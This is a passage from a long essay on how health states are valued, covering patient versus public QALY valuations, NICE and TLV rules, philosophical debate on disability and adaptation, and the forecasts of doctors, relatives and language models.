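Later experiments show that the results depend heavily on the method. The adaptation exercise in the larger study by Damschroder and colleagues left people's valuations unchanged. But Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya found that telling people they had "learnt to live" with extreme pain made them 32 percentage points less likely to choose the shorter, healthy life. The same words had no significant effect when the problem was being unable to walk, perhaps because people already expected to get used to that.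 An agency could therefore get quite different "informed" values from equally true descriptions, and someone would have to decide which description was fair.

In a 2008 article, Paul Dolan and Daniel Kahneman made the more radical proposal of basing the value of health on experienced utility, which is how life feels as people live it, instead of decision utility, which is how much people want something when they choose. People asked to put a value on an illness tend to think about the shock of becoming ill, so their choices can be a poor guide to the years that follow. Using experience would avoid many forecasting errors by patients as well as by the public. But if agencies measured only moods, a cure for kidney failure would seem to do little for patients' quality of life, and the agencies would ignore everything else that patients would give up years of life for.

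Versteegh and Brouwer argued in 2016 that agencies should consider both patients' and the public's preferences. Reporting results based on each would at least show when a decision depends on whose values the agency uses. The agency would still have to decide what to do when the results disagree, and using patients' values instead of the public's can make some treatments look better and others look worse.

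### A cure and a life-saving treatment

Suppose again that the public values life with a disability at 0.6 and people who have the disability value it at 0.8. One treatment cures the disability in a patient who has ten years left to live. Another saves the life of someone who will live with the disability for ten more years. Each costs £90,000, and the agency pays up to £30,000 per QALY.

| | Public's value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.8) |
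|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained from the cure | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per QALY of the cure | £22,500 | £45,000 |
| QALYs gained from saving the life | 6 | 8 |
| Cost per QALY of saving the life | £15,000 | £11,250 |

With the public's values, the agency would pay for both treatments. With the patients' values, it would refuse the cure, because people who rate their lives highly seem to have less to gain from it. The same ratings make saving their lives look more worthwhile. For any value v between 0 and 1, the cure gains 10 × (1 − v) QALYs and the life-saving treatment gains 10 × v, so raising v adds as much to the second gain as it takes from the first.

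Disabled people may reasonably object to both columns. Saving someone who would then live ten years in full health gains 10 QALYs, so both values rank saving a disabled person lower. Stolk and van Nooten read Menzel as arguing that an extra year of life should count equally for disabled and healthy people. They agree that disabled people have an equal claim to life-saving treatment, but they don't want to secure it by ignoring real differences in health. If the agency valued life with the disability at 1 to make the lives count equally, curing the disability would gain no QALYs.

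An agency could instead count every year of life saved as a full year and use valuations only for improvements in health. Saving the disabled person's life would then gain 10 QALYs, and the separate cure would still gain 4 by the public's values. But a drug that both saved the person's life and cured the disability would gain the same 10 as a drug that only saved the life. The agency would have no reason to pay more for the better drug unless it added another rule.

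The effects are reversed when patients rate a condition lower than the public does, as Damschroder and colleagues found they do for pain. An agency that switched to patients' values would assign more benefit to relieving pain and less to extending the lives of people who have it. The switch would therefore favour some treatments and conditions at the expense of others, rather than favouring patients as a group.

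Value sets normally aim at a population's mean valuation, which a few people with extreme views can shift. Manski and Mullahy propose that agencies could instead use another point in the distribution of valuations, such as the median or a value near the bottom. An agency especially concerned about the worst off would choose a low point. For a condition like locked-in syndrome, which leaves some patients content and others desperate, the choice of point could matter as much as whether the agency surveys patients or the public.

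### The rules in England and Sweden

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments offer the health service good value. Throughout 2025, its standard method was to score patients' answers to the three-level EQ-5D questionnaire using values that Paul Dolan published in 1997, based on time trade-offs by members of the British public.

In December 2025, NICE told its board that a new value set for the five-level questionnaire was coming, based on the preferences of 1,200 people in the UK (NICE, 2025). It consulted on the change in April 2026 and adopted the new set in August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, published by the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Under the plan in the consultation, companies would convert older answers from the three-level questionnaire to the new values, and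 NICE would apply the change only to guidance produced after the switch.

Researchers reworked 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and 2024 to see what difference the new values would make. The decisions covered a range of diseases but did not exactly mirror all of NICE's work. The ABPI reports that the effect differs between diseases and types of treatment, and wants NICE to take further steps if the change keeps new medicines from patients. The two-treatment example shows why the effects would differ. If life with a condition has a higher value in the new set than in the old one, curing the condition looks less worthwhile and extending the lives of people who have it looks more worthwhile, even though the public supplied both sets.

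NICE says in *Better data for better decisions* that the new set will make its calculations more accurate and closer to what matters to people today. The five-level questionnaire can record smaller differences in health, and the preferences are more recent. But neither improvement corrects the mistakes people make when they imagine an illness. A careful survey of 1,200 people can measure the public's view of severe pain precisely even if that view is wrong.

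Sweden gives patients a larger role. Its Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, TLV, decides which medicines the state subsidises. Advice dating from 2003 preferred values from people in the condition to average values from people who had only read a description of it, and gave the EQ-5D's public value set as an example of the latter. It also preferred the time trade-off and the standard gamble to simple rating scales. TLV's *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025) reprinted this advice and proposed replacing it.

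The new rules, TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), have applied since 1 October 2026. They require the values in a QALY calculation to start from what patients with the condition report about their own health-related quality of life. Patients may complete a general questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, or value their health directly with the standard gamble, the time trade-off or a rating scale. A company that uses a questionnaire must state which value set it applied. Companies that use TLV's optional application template, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, are also asked to explain why the values suit Swedish conditions.

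This rule is closer to England's than it may appear, because English evaluations also usually start with patients describing their health on a questionnaire. The two systems differ in how they convert those descriptions into values, but the Swedish rule no longer explicitly states that patients' values are better than the public's for this step. TLV said it was keeping the substance of its old advice and rewording it to make its preference clearer. Read literally, though, the new rule would let a company give patients the EQ-5D, apply a public value set and meet the requirement by naming the set.

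If companies do use patients' values, those values could affect the assessment of a cure more in Sweden than the two-treatment example suggests. TLV accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, and may judge severity partly by how many QALYs patients lose to the condition. High ratings from patients therefore reduce the measured benefit of a cure, and may also lower the cost per QALY that TLV will accept.

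TLV also has a safeguard against this. When it judges severity, it considers how far a condition limits people's activities and participation in society, as well as their symptoms. If a woman's illness stops her from travelling, TLV can count that limitation even if she no longer minds it. This partly addresses Stolk and van Nooten's concern about lost opportunities without asking the public to imagine her life.

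## Whether the outsider's error vindicates the insider: the philosophical arguments

The research on forecasting errors suggests an argument for giving insiders the last word about their own conditions:

1. Outsiders rate life in a condition low because they make known errors, such as immune neglect and the focusing illusion.
2. A rating that comes from an error deserves no weight.
3. Insiders know the life first-hand and report that they live well.
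4. Therefore insiders' valuations should prevail over outsiders'.

The first premise holds better for some conditions than for others. Healthy people badly misjudge the moods of dialysis patients, but participants in Cheek and Shafir's studies seem to have underestimated how much a new misfortune hurts a poor person. Even where outsiders are clearly too gloomy, each later step of the argument needs defending.

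### The case for believing insiders

Goering (2008) argues in *‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’* that bioethicists tend to discount what disabled people say about their lives, and should instead presume that they are right. Evidence can still override that presumption. Goering also grants that impairments vary widely and that people with very profound ones may be unable to express a view. But the research on forecasting strengthens the case for the presumption. When a woman in a wheelchair says she is happy and a stranger doubts it, the doubt often comes from how the stranger imagines life in a wheelchair. If the stranger imagines it as worse than it is, there is little reason left to doubt her.

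Doubting her may also be unjust. Marsh (2019) explains in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* that Barnes applies Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credit. Barnes points out that most people once thought it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. The majority's common sense about minorities' lives therefore has a poor record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ron Amundson's *Quality of Life, Disability, and Hedonic Psychology* (2010) among the works opposed to dismissing disabled people's testimony as a product of adaptive preferences.

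Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, blames the outsider's intuition itself. Disabled people's reports seem paradoxical only to someone who assumes that non-disabled people can know what a disabled life is like, and that their horror at it is an objective judgment. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can judge a transformative experience, one that changes what they know or who they are, by imagining it beforehand. Becoming a parent is an example. Reynolds discusses an exception raised in the debate about such experiences, that nobody needs to try being eaten by sharks, or having a leg amputated without anaesthetic, to know that it would be bad. Reynolds replies that an amputation is a single event, and that its horror is no guide to the years of using a wheelchair or a prosthetic leg that follow.

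This is a plausible explanation of one common mistake, which is like judging the shock of going blind when asked about being blind. It explains less when the horrible part continues, as with constant nerve pain, because someone who dreads that pain isn't confusing an event with the life that follows.

### Losing a reason for pessimism

Showing that an outsider's gloom comes from an error removes a reason for pessimism without giving a reason for optimism. Similarly, a thermometer jammed at 5 degrees is no evidence of whether the day is cold or warm. A reason for optimism has to come from the insiders' own reports.

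Outsiders' forecasts are usually informative, even though many exaggerate the harm. Healthy people in the study by Lacey and colleagues exaggerated how much lung disease lowers quality of life, but they seem to have been right that it does. It therefore makes more sense to correct an outsider's rating, as far as anyone can estimate the error, than to ignore the rating.

Outsiders may also have reasons to dread a condition that don't depend on predicting how they would feel. A pianist who dreads going deaf may wrongly predict lifelong misery. But she may also think music is one of the best things in anyone's life, and learning how well people adapt gives her no reason to change her mind about that.

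### What an insider's experience can establish

Marsh sympathizes with the case for trust but thinks it supports some claims better than others. Suppose Anita has been deaf from birth. She might say that she values being deaf and wouldn't wish it away. Her experience is excellent evidence for that, and Marsh thinks it would be unjust not to believe her. She might also say that deafness doesn't make her worse off, or that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. Her experience is weaker evidence for these claims.

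But Anita has never lived as a hearing person, so she is comparing her life with one she has never had. Marsh, who teaches philosophy in Minnesota, feels confident of being happier there than as a lawyer in Australia, but admits having no experience of the job or the country. Hearing people have the same problem when they insist that they would have been less happy if they had been born deaf. Insiders' guesses don't always favor their own condition. Dialysis patients, for example, overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease.

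If Anita had lost her hearing at 30, she could compare hearing and being deaf from her own experience, though she would have to rely on her memory of hearing. She would also have to count the difficulty of the change itself. Learning to sign, finding new work and losing touch with hearing friends might make her life as a whole worse, even if being deaf was no worse than hearing once she had got used to it.

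Some disabled people make the more cautious claim that their disability wouldn't make them worse off in a just society. This is even harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would have to speculate twice, first about how a disabled person would fare in a society without prejudice against disabled people, and then about how the same person would fare there without the disability. Nobody has lived either life, and people disagree about what justice would require.

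Studies of large groups can provide some of the missing evidence. Marsh notes that if deaf people generally did as well as hearing people, Anita would have reason to think that hearing would not have made her happier, although that reason would no longer come from her own experience. Hiller's review contains such evidence for spina bifida and cerebral palsy. The panel studies suggest that most people who become disabled as adults would have been more satisfied without the disability.

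Disabled people also disagree with each other. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who counts osteoarthritis among disabilities that would be bad even if all stigma disappeared. The writer Ellen Painter Dollar says her brittle-bone disorder is not good, no matter how much wisdom or love comes from living with it. A few people like them could lower the average well-being of disabled people. If nine in ten lived exactly as well as everyone else and the tenth was 3 points worse off on a ten-point scale, the average would be 0.3 points lower.

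Anyone who trusts insiders' testimony has to trust Steinhart's and Dollar's too. The natural conclusion is that disability is bad for some people and not for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a similar view, that most disabilities have a large effect on a person's life, which can be good or bad, and that the average effect is often somewhat negative in the world as it is.

### Goods that people can lose without feeling worse

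Even if insiders are right about how they feel and how they would otherwise have felt, they may still have lost something, unless well-being consists only of feeling well.

The economist Amartya Sen denied this in 1980. He argued that a disabled man with a cheerful temperament may be as happy as anyone else and still have a claim to help because of what he can't do. Sen later made a similar point about people in lasting poverty who learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that a measure of their pleasure would hide how little they have.

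The philosopher Dan Brock applied the idea to disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that disabled people may do well by their own standards, partly because they adapt. But he thought that serious disabilities keep people from valuable activities and experiences, and so make their lives less rich and give them less control over how they live.

Whether Brock is right depends partly on how broadly one describes the relevant goods. A blind woman can't see paintings, but she may experience as much beauty through music as a sighted person does through both. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman argue that the important goods come in many forms, and that most people have more ways of getting them than they need. Martha Nussbaum's early lists of what a flourishing life requires included the use of the five senses, which ruled out everyone who was blind or deaf.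 She later changed the requirement to being able to use the senses, because she recognized how well many disabled people live.

However, a person with fewer ways of getting a good is at greater risk of losing it, even if she is as well off as anyone now. If the blind woman also goes deaf, she loses most of her access to art, while a sighted person who goes deaf can still visit a gallery.

In *Wealth, Disability, and Happiness* (2011), the philosopher Dan Moller also tried to explain why disabled people report living well when outsiders think they live badly. Edwards (2013), in *The Anomalous Wellbeing of Disabled People*, agrees with Moller that people value more than happiness, but objects that he takes the definition of well-being for granted and doesn't ask who gets to define it. Edwards also thinks Moller neglects the social circumstances of disabled people's lives, and wants research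 to include their own voices.

Nussbaum's revision supports Edwards on the first point. People with five working senses may easily mistake their own way of living well for the only one. But some disabled people say they have lost something important, so listening to them won't always lead to a more cheerful conclusion. Sackett and Torrance's dialysis patients would have given up many years of life to be well, although later patients reported mostly pleasant moods. The argument for vindicating insiders moves too quickly from how they feel to how they value their condition. If their valuations should prevail, then so should these patients' judgment that life on dialysis is much worse than life in good health, unless the patients are themselves mistaken.

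Other testimony is about what people do rather than how they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled, made art with her mouth, and took her blender out to dinner so she could eat lobster with her friends. Adaptation can't have created her practice or her friends, even if it distorted her sense of how happy she was.

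In *Ways to Be Worse Off*, Stoner argues that people can be worse off in two distinct ways, one typified by hassles and the other by loneliness. Disability usually makes people worse off in the first way but not the second. If so, an outsider thinking about broken lifts and an insider thinking about her friends may give opposite answers and both be right.

### Quick recovery from grief

A woman may expect to be inconsolable for years if her husband dies. If she is cheerful again six months after the funeral, her forecast was wrong. But it is much less clear that her later mood is a better measure of what she lost.

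In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) asks whether people have reason to regret recovering so easily from bereavement. He cites research in which nearly half of bereaved spouses did not show even mild depression, and concludes that most people have little distress after the first few months. In the German panel, however, widows and widowers took years to regain their earlier satisfaction with life. Someone can avoid depression and still be less satisfied for a long time. Moller thinks his argument would still apply if intense grief usually lasted a few years.

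Moller rejects the suggestion that people who recover quickly never cared much. They made sacrifices for their spouses and suffered when anything went wrong for them, which is good evidence of love. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) adds evidence from a project that interviewed about 1,500 married people and followed them for nearly ten years. The marriages of those who coped well with a spouse's death had been much like anyone else's.

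Moller finds two other reasons for regret. One concerns how much we matter to the people who love us. If a baseball team does just as well after its star pitcher leaves, he was less important to it than he thought. A wife who knows that her husband would soon be happy again, perhaps with someone else, may feel that she too matters less than she thought.

The other concerns the survivor's understanding. Moller suggests that emotions work somewhat like sense organs, through which people perceive what is good or bad. A man can know that his wife is dead without having fully taken it in. On this view, once his grief fades, his life is easier but he can no longer properly see how much he has lost.

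Moller answers anyone who sees nothing to regret in this by imagining people who would walk through fire for their spouses but who, if a spouse dropped dead in front of them, would shrug and check what was on television. Most of us find these people disturbing, so we must think grief has some value. Moller also imagines people whose grief is as deep after fifty years as after half an hour. He doesn't recommend being like them, and he accepts that our actual resilience may be best for us overall, claiming only that it has a drawback.

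Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder answer the worry about importance by distinguishing helping someone function from helping to make them who they are. A wife may have led her husband to love modern dance or to question beliefs he had always held, and that remains true even if he copes well without her. Remarrying would show that someone else could also give him company and security, but he may still have loved his first wife for qualities that only she had.

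They also reply to the worry about blindness, arguing that brief but intense sadness can give a person deep and lasting insight into a loss. The bereaved parents whom Levine and colleagues mention suggest another answer. If thinking about their dead child still distresses them, they have not lost sight of what happened, however seldom they think about it. Moller's shrugging widowers, by contrast, would feel nothing even when they thought about their wives. We can't tell these two cases apart from someone's average mood.

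In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Smuts thinks that Moller has misidentified the main source of our dismay, which is the prospect of no longer caring about the person rather than of forgetting how much they once mattered.

Bereavement is a hard case for the vindication argument because how a survivor feels can differ from how she judges her loss without any mistake on her part. A widow may be cheerful and still say truthfully that her husband's death was the worst thing that ever happened to her. An outsider who expected her to be miserable forever was wrong about her moods but may have been right about the size of her loss. If she said instead that she had lost little, her good mood would be poor evidence that she was right. In the project that followed married people, the quality of the marriage did not determine who coped well, so we can't infer how good a marriage was from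 how well the survivor copes.

### When coping is learning and when it is distortion

Outsiders go wrong partly because they overlook how people cope, yet critics cite the same coping as a reason to distrust insiders. Suppose a man who can no longer walk persuades himself that walking was overrated, and rates his life higher as a result. An outsider who didn't foresee this made a bad forecast. But once she learns why he rates his life higher, she also has a reason to doubt the rating.

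How serious this problem is depends on which error outsiders made. If it was the focusing illusion, correcting it doesn't discredit insiders. A dialysis patient who spends the afternoon thinking about her grandchildren hasn't deceived herself about dialysis. The problem is more serious if the error was immune neglect, because outsiders then overlooked people's tendency to explain bad news away, and a comforting explanation needn't be true.

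Even so, comforting explanations can depend on the facts. The women in the job-rejection experiment got over rejection by a single judge more easily than rejection by a panel, and one judge's decision really was weaker evidence about their abilities. They may have been making excuses, but they recovered better when they had better grounds for discounting the rejection.

Coping also involves more than making excuses. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* includes people's judgments, coping strategies, and social and physical surroundings in its account of adaptation. The elements of adaptation that Menzel and colleagues considered range from new skills to denial. Two tests can help tell learning from distortion.

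One test is whether the person would have reached a different view if things had gone differently. A woman who takes up wheelchair basketball and finds she loves it has learned something, because she might have hated it. A man who decides the day after his accident that everything happens for the best would probably have said so after any accident. The other test is whether the person still holds the view after learning where it came from. The woman can explain how she came to love basketball. The man may find his belief less convincing if he realizes he would have held it whatever had happened to him.

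Getting used to something is neither learning nor distortion. Someone who no longer minds a constant ringing in her ears feels better, but she may have no new belief about it, true or false.

The best-known example of a suspect preference is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the fox's preference arose without reflection, in response to the grapes being out of reach. Nussbaum objects that such preferences are for something worse than the alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes replies that critics can't use Nussbaum's objection against people who are content with a disability, because whether the disability makes life worse is what is in dispute. The two tests avoid this problem because neither assumes that any condition is bad, and healthy people can fail them too.

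Barnes also argues that the idea of adaptive preferences proves too much, since a bigot could use it to dismiss a gay man who says he is happy to be gay. Marsh is less impressed, because a sceptic about disability can reply that being gay isn't bad for anyone, so there is no mistaken contentment to explain. Marsh adds that Barnes's appeal to past prejudice can have the same problem, since it might oblige us to believe a hermit who says that having no wish or ability to enjoy other people's company is just another way of being different.

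Marsh prefers to defend insiders by arguing that healthy people adapt too. Over the past century they have become richer, freer and longer-lived without clearly becoming happier, so they seem to overlook benefits. They also seem to overlook harms, since about four in five people have an optimism bias, and most remain content with lives that include illness, failure and the deaths of people they love. If adaptation makes disabled people's reports untrustworthy, sceptics should distrust their own reports too.

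This is a good argument against singling out disabled people. It doesn't show that their reports are accurate, because a consistent sceptic could conclude that nearly everyone overrates their life. A sceptic could also suggest that people who have more to cope with overrate their lives by more. That is possible, but it needs evidence, and the ranking study by Lacey and colleagues offers little, because patients judged illnesses other than their own much as healthy people did.

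Marsh's final argument concerns moral risk. If disabled people are right about their lives, doubting them is painful and disrespectful, so even someone who is unsure has a reason to listen harder. But Marsh acknowledges, citing Amundson, that being too positive could leave disabled people with fewer resources. This happened when the health agency refused to pay for a cure because patients rated their lives so highly. The argument from risk is therefore a better guide to how people should treat each other than to what number an agency should use.

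### Judging a change before and after it

An outsider who dreads paralysis may later become an insider who lives with it. If the person's judgment of paralysis changes, the later judgment is not obviously right.

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo has argued that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. Suppose a climber loses the use of his legs and, over several years, comes to care more about painting than he ever did about mountains. Painting may now be better for him than climbing would be, because of the person he has become. But his younger self had a reason to object to becoming that person. On this view, he can be right to value his present life and have been right to fear the accident.

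The change in values causes a further problem when one person decides for another. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) rejects "you'll be glad I did it" as a justification, because the decision may shape the values by which the other person later judges it. For example, parents may have to decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that provides a sense of sound. The child may grow up glad to hear if they choose the implant, or glad to be deaf if they don't. If the child would be glad either way, that gladness can't show which choice is better.

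Later contentment is more useful evidence when it bears on the reason someone gives now. If a woman refuses a life-saving amputation only because she expects to be miserable afterwards, she ought to know that most amputees are not miserable, if that is true. But if she refuses because she can't accept a life without dancing, telling her that she will stop caring about dancing doesn't answer her objection, because that may be what she fears most. Moller quotes a passage from Proust in which the dread of losing people we love grows worse at the thought that we will one day be indifferent to their absence.

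One might object that people who can't predict their feelings don't know what they value. Tooming and Miyazono (2023) argue that people need affective forecasts to know what they value. They discuss Katherine, who wonders whether she values having another child. She lingers over her son's outgrown clothes, feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, and concludes that she does. But after the birth she feels disappointment and regret. Tooming and Miyazono think these feelings undermine her earlier belief by showing that she valued the prospect only superficially or not at all.

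Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, agrees that valuing something involves being disposed to have certain feelings about it, but argues that people can know what they value without forecasting those feelings. They need a correct theory of what valuing involves instead. For example, a person who thinks that valuing a friend means never being bored by him may wrongly conclude that she doesn't value him.

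If Craciun is right, the woman who refuses the amputation can know that she values dancing even if she is badly wrong about how she would feel a year later. It doesn't follow that she knows how much she values it. When she says she would rather die than live without dancing, she is weighing dancing against everything else in her future. If she wrongly believes that the rest of her life would be joyless, correcting that belief might change her decision without changing her love of dancing.

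### Conclusions under different theories of well-being

How much of the vindication argument survives depends on what makes a life go well.

| Theory of well-being | What correcting outsiders' forecasts can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | That outsiders underrate insiders' well-being itself | Whether insiders report their feelings accurately, and how they would otherwise have felt |
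| Desire theory, counting present desires | That outsiders misjudge what insiders will come to want and get | Whether the desires people had before the change also count |
| Desire theory, counting only well-formed desires | The same, where insiders' new desires come from learning | Which new desires come from distortion |
| Objective theory | That insiders have more happiness than outsiders expect, if happiness is one of the goods | Whether insiders have lost other goods |

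Hedonism best supports the first half of the argument. If only feelings matter, outsiders who mispredict feelings have misjudged how well someone's life is going, and getting used to a condition is a real gain. But under hedonism, insiders' valuations have no special authority. A patient usually knows best how she feels, but she may overestimate how much happier a cure would make her. In that case, a hedonist should ignore how much she would give up for it.

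Desire theories give authority to what insiders want, with some exceptions for desires that rest on mistakes or come from distortion. So on these theories, a forecast of someone's mood can't settle how well off they are. If a cheerful patient badly wants to be cured, a desire theorist has to count that unmet desire against her well-being, even if a cure would barely lift her mood.

On an objective theory, an insider can be sincere, clear-headed and happy, and still be wrong about how well her life is going. Outsiders have no special authority either. They are just as capable of overlooking goods, as Nussbaum did in her first lists, and are less likely to know which goods a condition takes away. The theories may also agree about most people, because objective lists often include happiness, and other goods on them, such as friendship and achievement, tend to make people happier.

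Philosophers of well-being disagree about a dialysis patient who is in a good mood most of the day but would give up four of her next ten years to be well. Suppose the cure would hardly improve her mood. A hedonist would think the trade a mistake, since she would lose four fairly happy years for little in return. A desire theorist would respect it if she understood what she was choosing. An objective theorist would want to know what she could do with six healthy years that she can't do with ten on dialysis.

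## Doctors, families and language models as outside predictors

Patients have to choose treatments while philosophers still disagree about what makes a life go well. They may ask a doctor, a relative or a chatbot what living with a condition is like, but most of these advisers will never have had it.

### Doctors' expectations

For *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues asked 714 American doctors in seven specialties to compare the quality of life of people with significant disability with that of people without disability. About 82 per cent thought it was a little or a lot worse. Iezzoni and colleagues suggest that many doctors may be biased, and doubt that so many would say the same about patients from ethnic minorities.

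The doctors aren't necessarily wrong, though, since panel studies also find that people who become disabled are less satisfied with life on average. Doctors may still exaggerate the difference, but we can't tell from the 82 per cent figure, which combines "a little worse" with "a lot worse". The question also covered disability in general, and a doctor might answer differently about deafness than about paralysis.

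In the same survey, only 41 per cent of the doctors were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients, and only 57 per cent strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients. But Iezzoni and colleagues did not examine how these views affected treatment.

An older study better shows how far medical staff can misjudge a condition. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (Gerhart and colleagues, 1994) surveyed 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres and compared their answers with those given earlier by 128 survivors of high spinal cord injuries.

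| | Emergency staff, imagining a severe injury | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to be alive | 18% | 92% |
| Average or better quality of life | 17% | 86% |

The survivors' group leaves out everyone who died, including anyone who refused treatment, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if none of those who died would have been glad to be alive, there would have to be about four of them for every survivor to bring the 92 per cent down to 18.

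These expectations could affect who survives. Among the staff, 41 per cent thought that efforts to resuscitate people with severe spinal injuries were too aggressive, and 28 per cent thought that a patient's future quality of life should influence which treatments to provide. Twenty-two per cent would want nothing done to keep them alive if they had such an injury themselves. Emergency staff see patients at their worst and rarely see them at home two years later, so their work may do little to correct their expectations.

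Doctors can also disagree with patients about what matters. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* opens with a story about two equally effective drug schedules for kidney cancer, one with three ten-day courses separated by two-month breaks and the other with thirty days in a row. Patients reportedly preferred to get their suffering over with, but doctors thought it inhumane to give them no rest. The story came from a drug company representative promoting the unbroken schedule, so it is weak evidence about what patients want. But if it is true, the doctors may have understood how each schedule felt and still been wrong about which one their patients would choose.

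### Challenging a patient's forecast

Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold argued in 2008 that three forecasting errors can affect serious treatment decisions. Patients may think only about what an illness will change, underestimate their ability to cope, or fail to foresee that their values will shift. The last is harder to call a mistake, since a patient may foresee the change in her values and refuse treatment partly because of it.

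In the same year, Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain argued that doctors should challenge patients' distorted forecasts. A woman with breast cancer, for example, may think so much about the scar from surgery that she overlooks the benefits of treatment. In *Affective forecasting may impact medical ethics*, an interview about the article, Rhodes recommends teaching doctors techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question their own assumptions. Rhodes accepts that this is paternalistic but considers it justified because the patient's judgment is likely to be distorted. Rhodes and Strain also warn that doctors and policymakers can have distorted fears of their own, and may impose those fears on the patients they are trying to protect.

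Gligorov (2009), in *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, agrees that the research could improve how doctors talk to patients, but denies that a poor forecast makes someone unable to decide. A patient who overestimates her future misery can still understand her diagnosis, see how it applies to her and give reasons that fit her values. Gligorov also rejects the idea that paternalism would restore her autonomy in the way that treating depression can restore a patient's usual judgment, because most people ordinarily overestimate the effects of bad news.

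This is a good argument against overruling the patient, but not against informing her. If she is able to decide, she has the right to choose, even if she knows too little to choose well. If she refuses an operation because she expects to be miserable, the doctor can tell her how patients usually feel afterwards and ask whether she would still refuse if she expected to feel as they do. If she says yes, her refusal doesn't depend on her forecast, and correcting it further would only pressure her.

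Gligorov thinks doctors may escape the bias because they predict other people's feelings from experience with past patients. The survey of emergency staff doesn't refute this, since the staff were imagining their own injuries. But when Walasek and colleagues asked members of the public to judge an average person's life instead of their own, the forecasts were no less gloomy. Experience probably helps a kidney specialist who sees the same patients for ten years more than it helps a doctor who treats them once. But even the specialist mostly sees them in a clinic, where they come to talk about what is wrong.

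### Relatives' predictions

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurately relatives can answer, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to patients who can still decide, ask which treatments they would want, and ask their relatives to guess the patients' answers.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that, across 16 studies, relatives and other representatives correctly guessed which treatments patients would want about 68 per cent of the time. Representatives chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. A later review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71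 per cent, with individual results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking about a patient's wishes beforehand helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, while one study in the dementia review linked earlier conversations to greater accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such conversations mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know.

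High percentages can also be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered imaginary strokes. Relatives correctly predicted whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment in 96 per cent of cases. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have done slightly better. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.18 for this question.

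Relatives may also confuse the patient's wishes with their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that people want to respect what their partner wants but can't entirely put aside their own wishes. Some of their errors may arise because they are more or less willing to take risks than their partner.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions of patients' treatment choices with those of a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and relatives 78.4 per cent. The researchers expected a version that used patients' age, education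 and other characteristics to do better. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else supported the use of predictive software, but they wanted to decide how it was used.

The relatives and the rule had to predict what patients said they would want in a condition that most of them were only imagining, not how they would feel in it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence as bad as death or worse. A daughter who remembers her father saying this may predict his choice correctly. But if he had never been incontinent, he may have been wrong about how he would live with it, and her prediction would repeat his mistake.

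A relative or a computer program can therefore score well in these studies without knowing anything about life with the condition. She still has reason to consider what he said, because he may have cared about dignity and not only about how he would feel.

### Language models and well-being

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text, much of it written by people about conditions they have never experienced. A model might repeat these outsiders' mistakes, but it might also have learned from insiders' accounts and from research on adaptation, so researchers need to measure how it predicts well-being.

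Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Each model received a description of a person's age, income, health, work, sense of freedom and other circumstances, and estimated how satisfied that person was with life. The estimates were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a scale up to 10. A standard statistical formula was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other answers from the same survey. The errors were largest for people dissatisfied with their lives.

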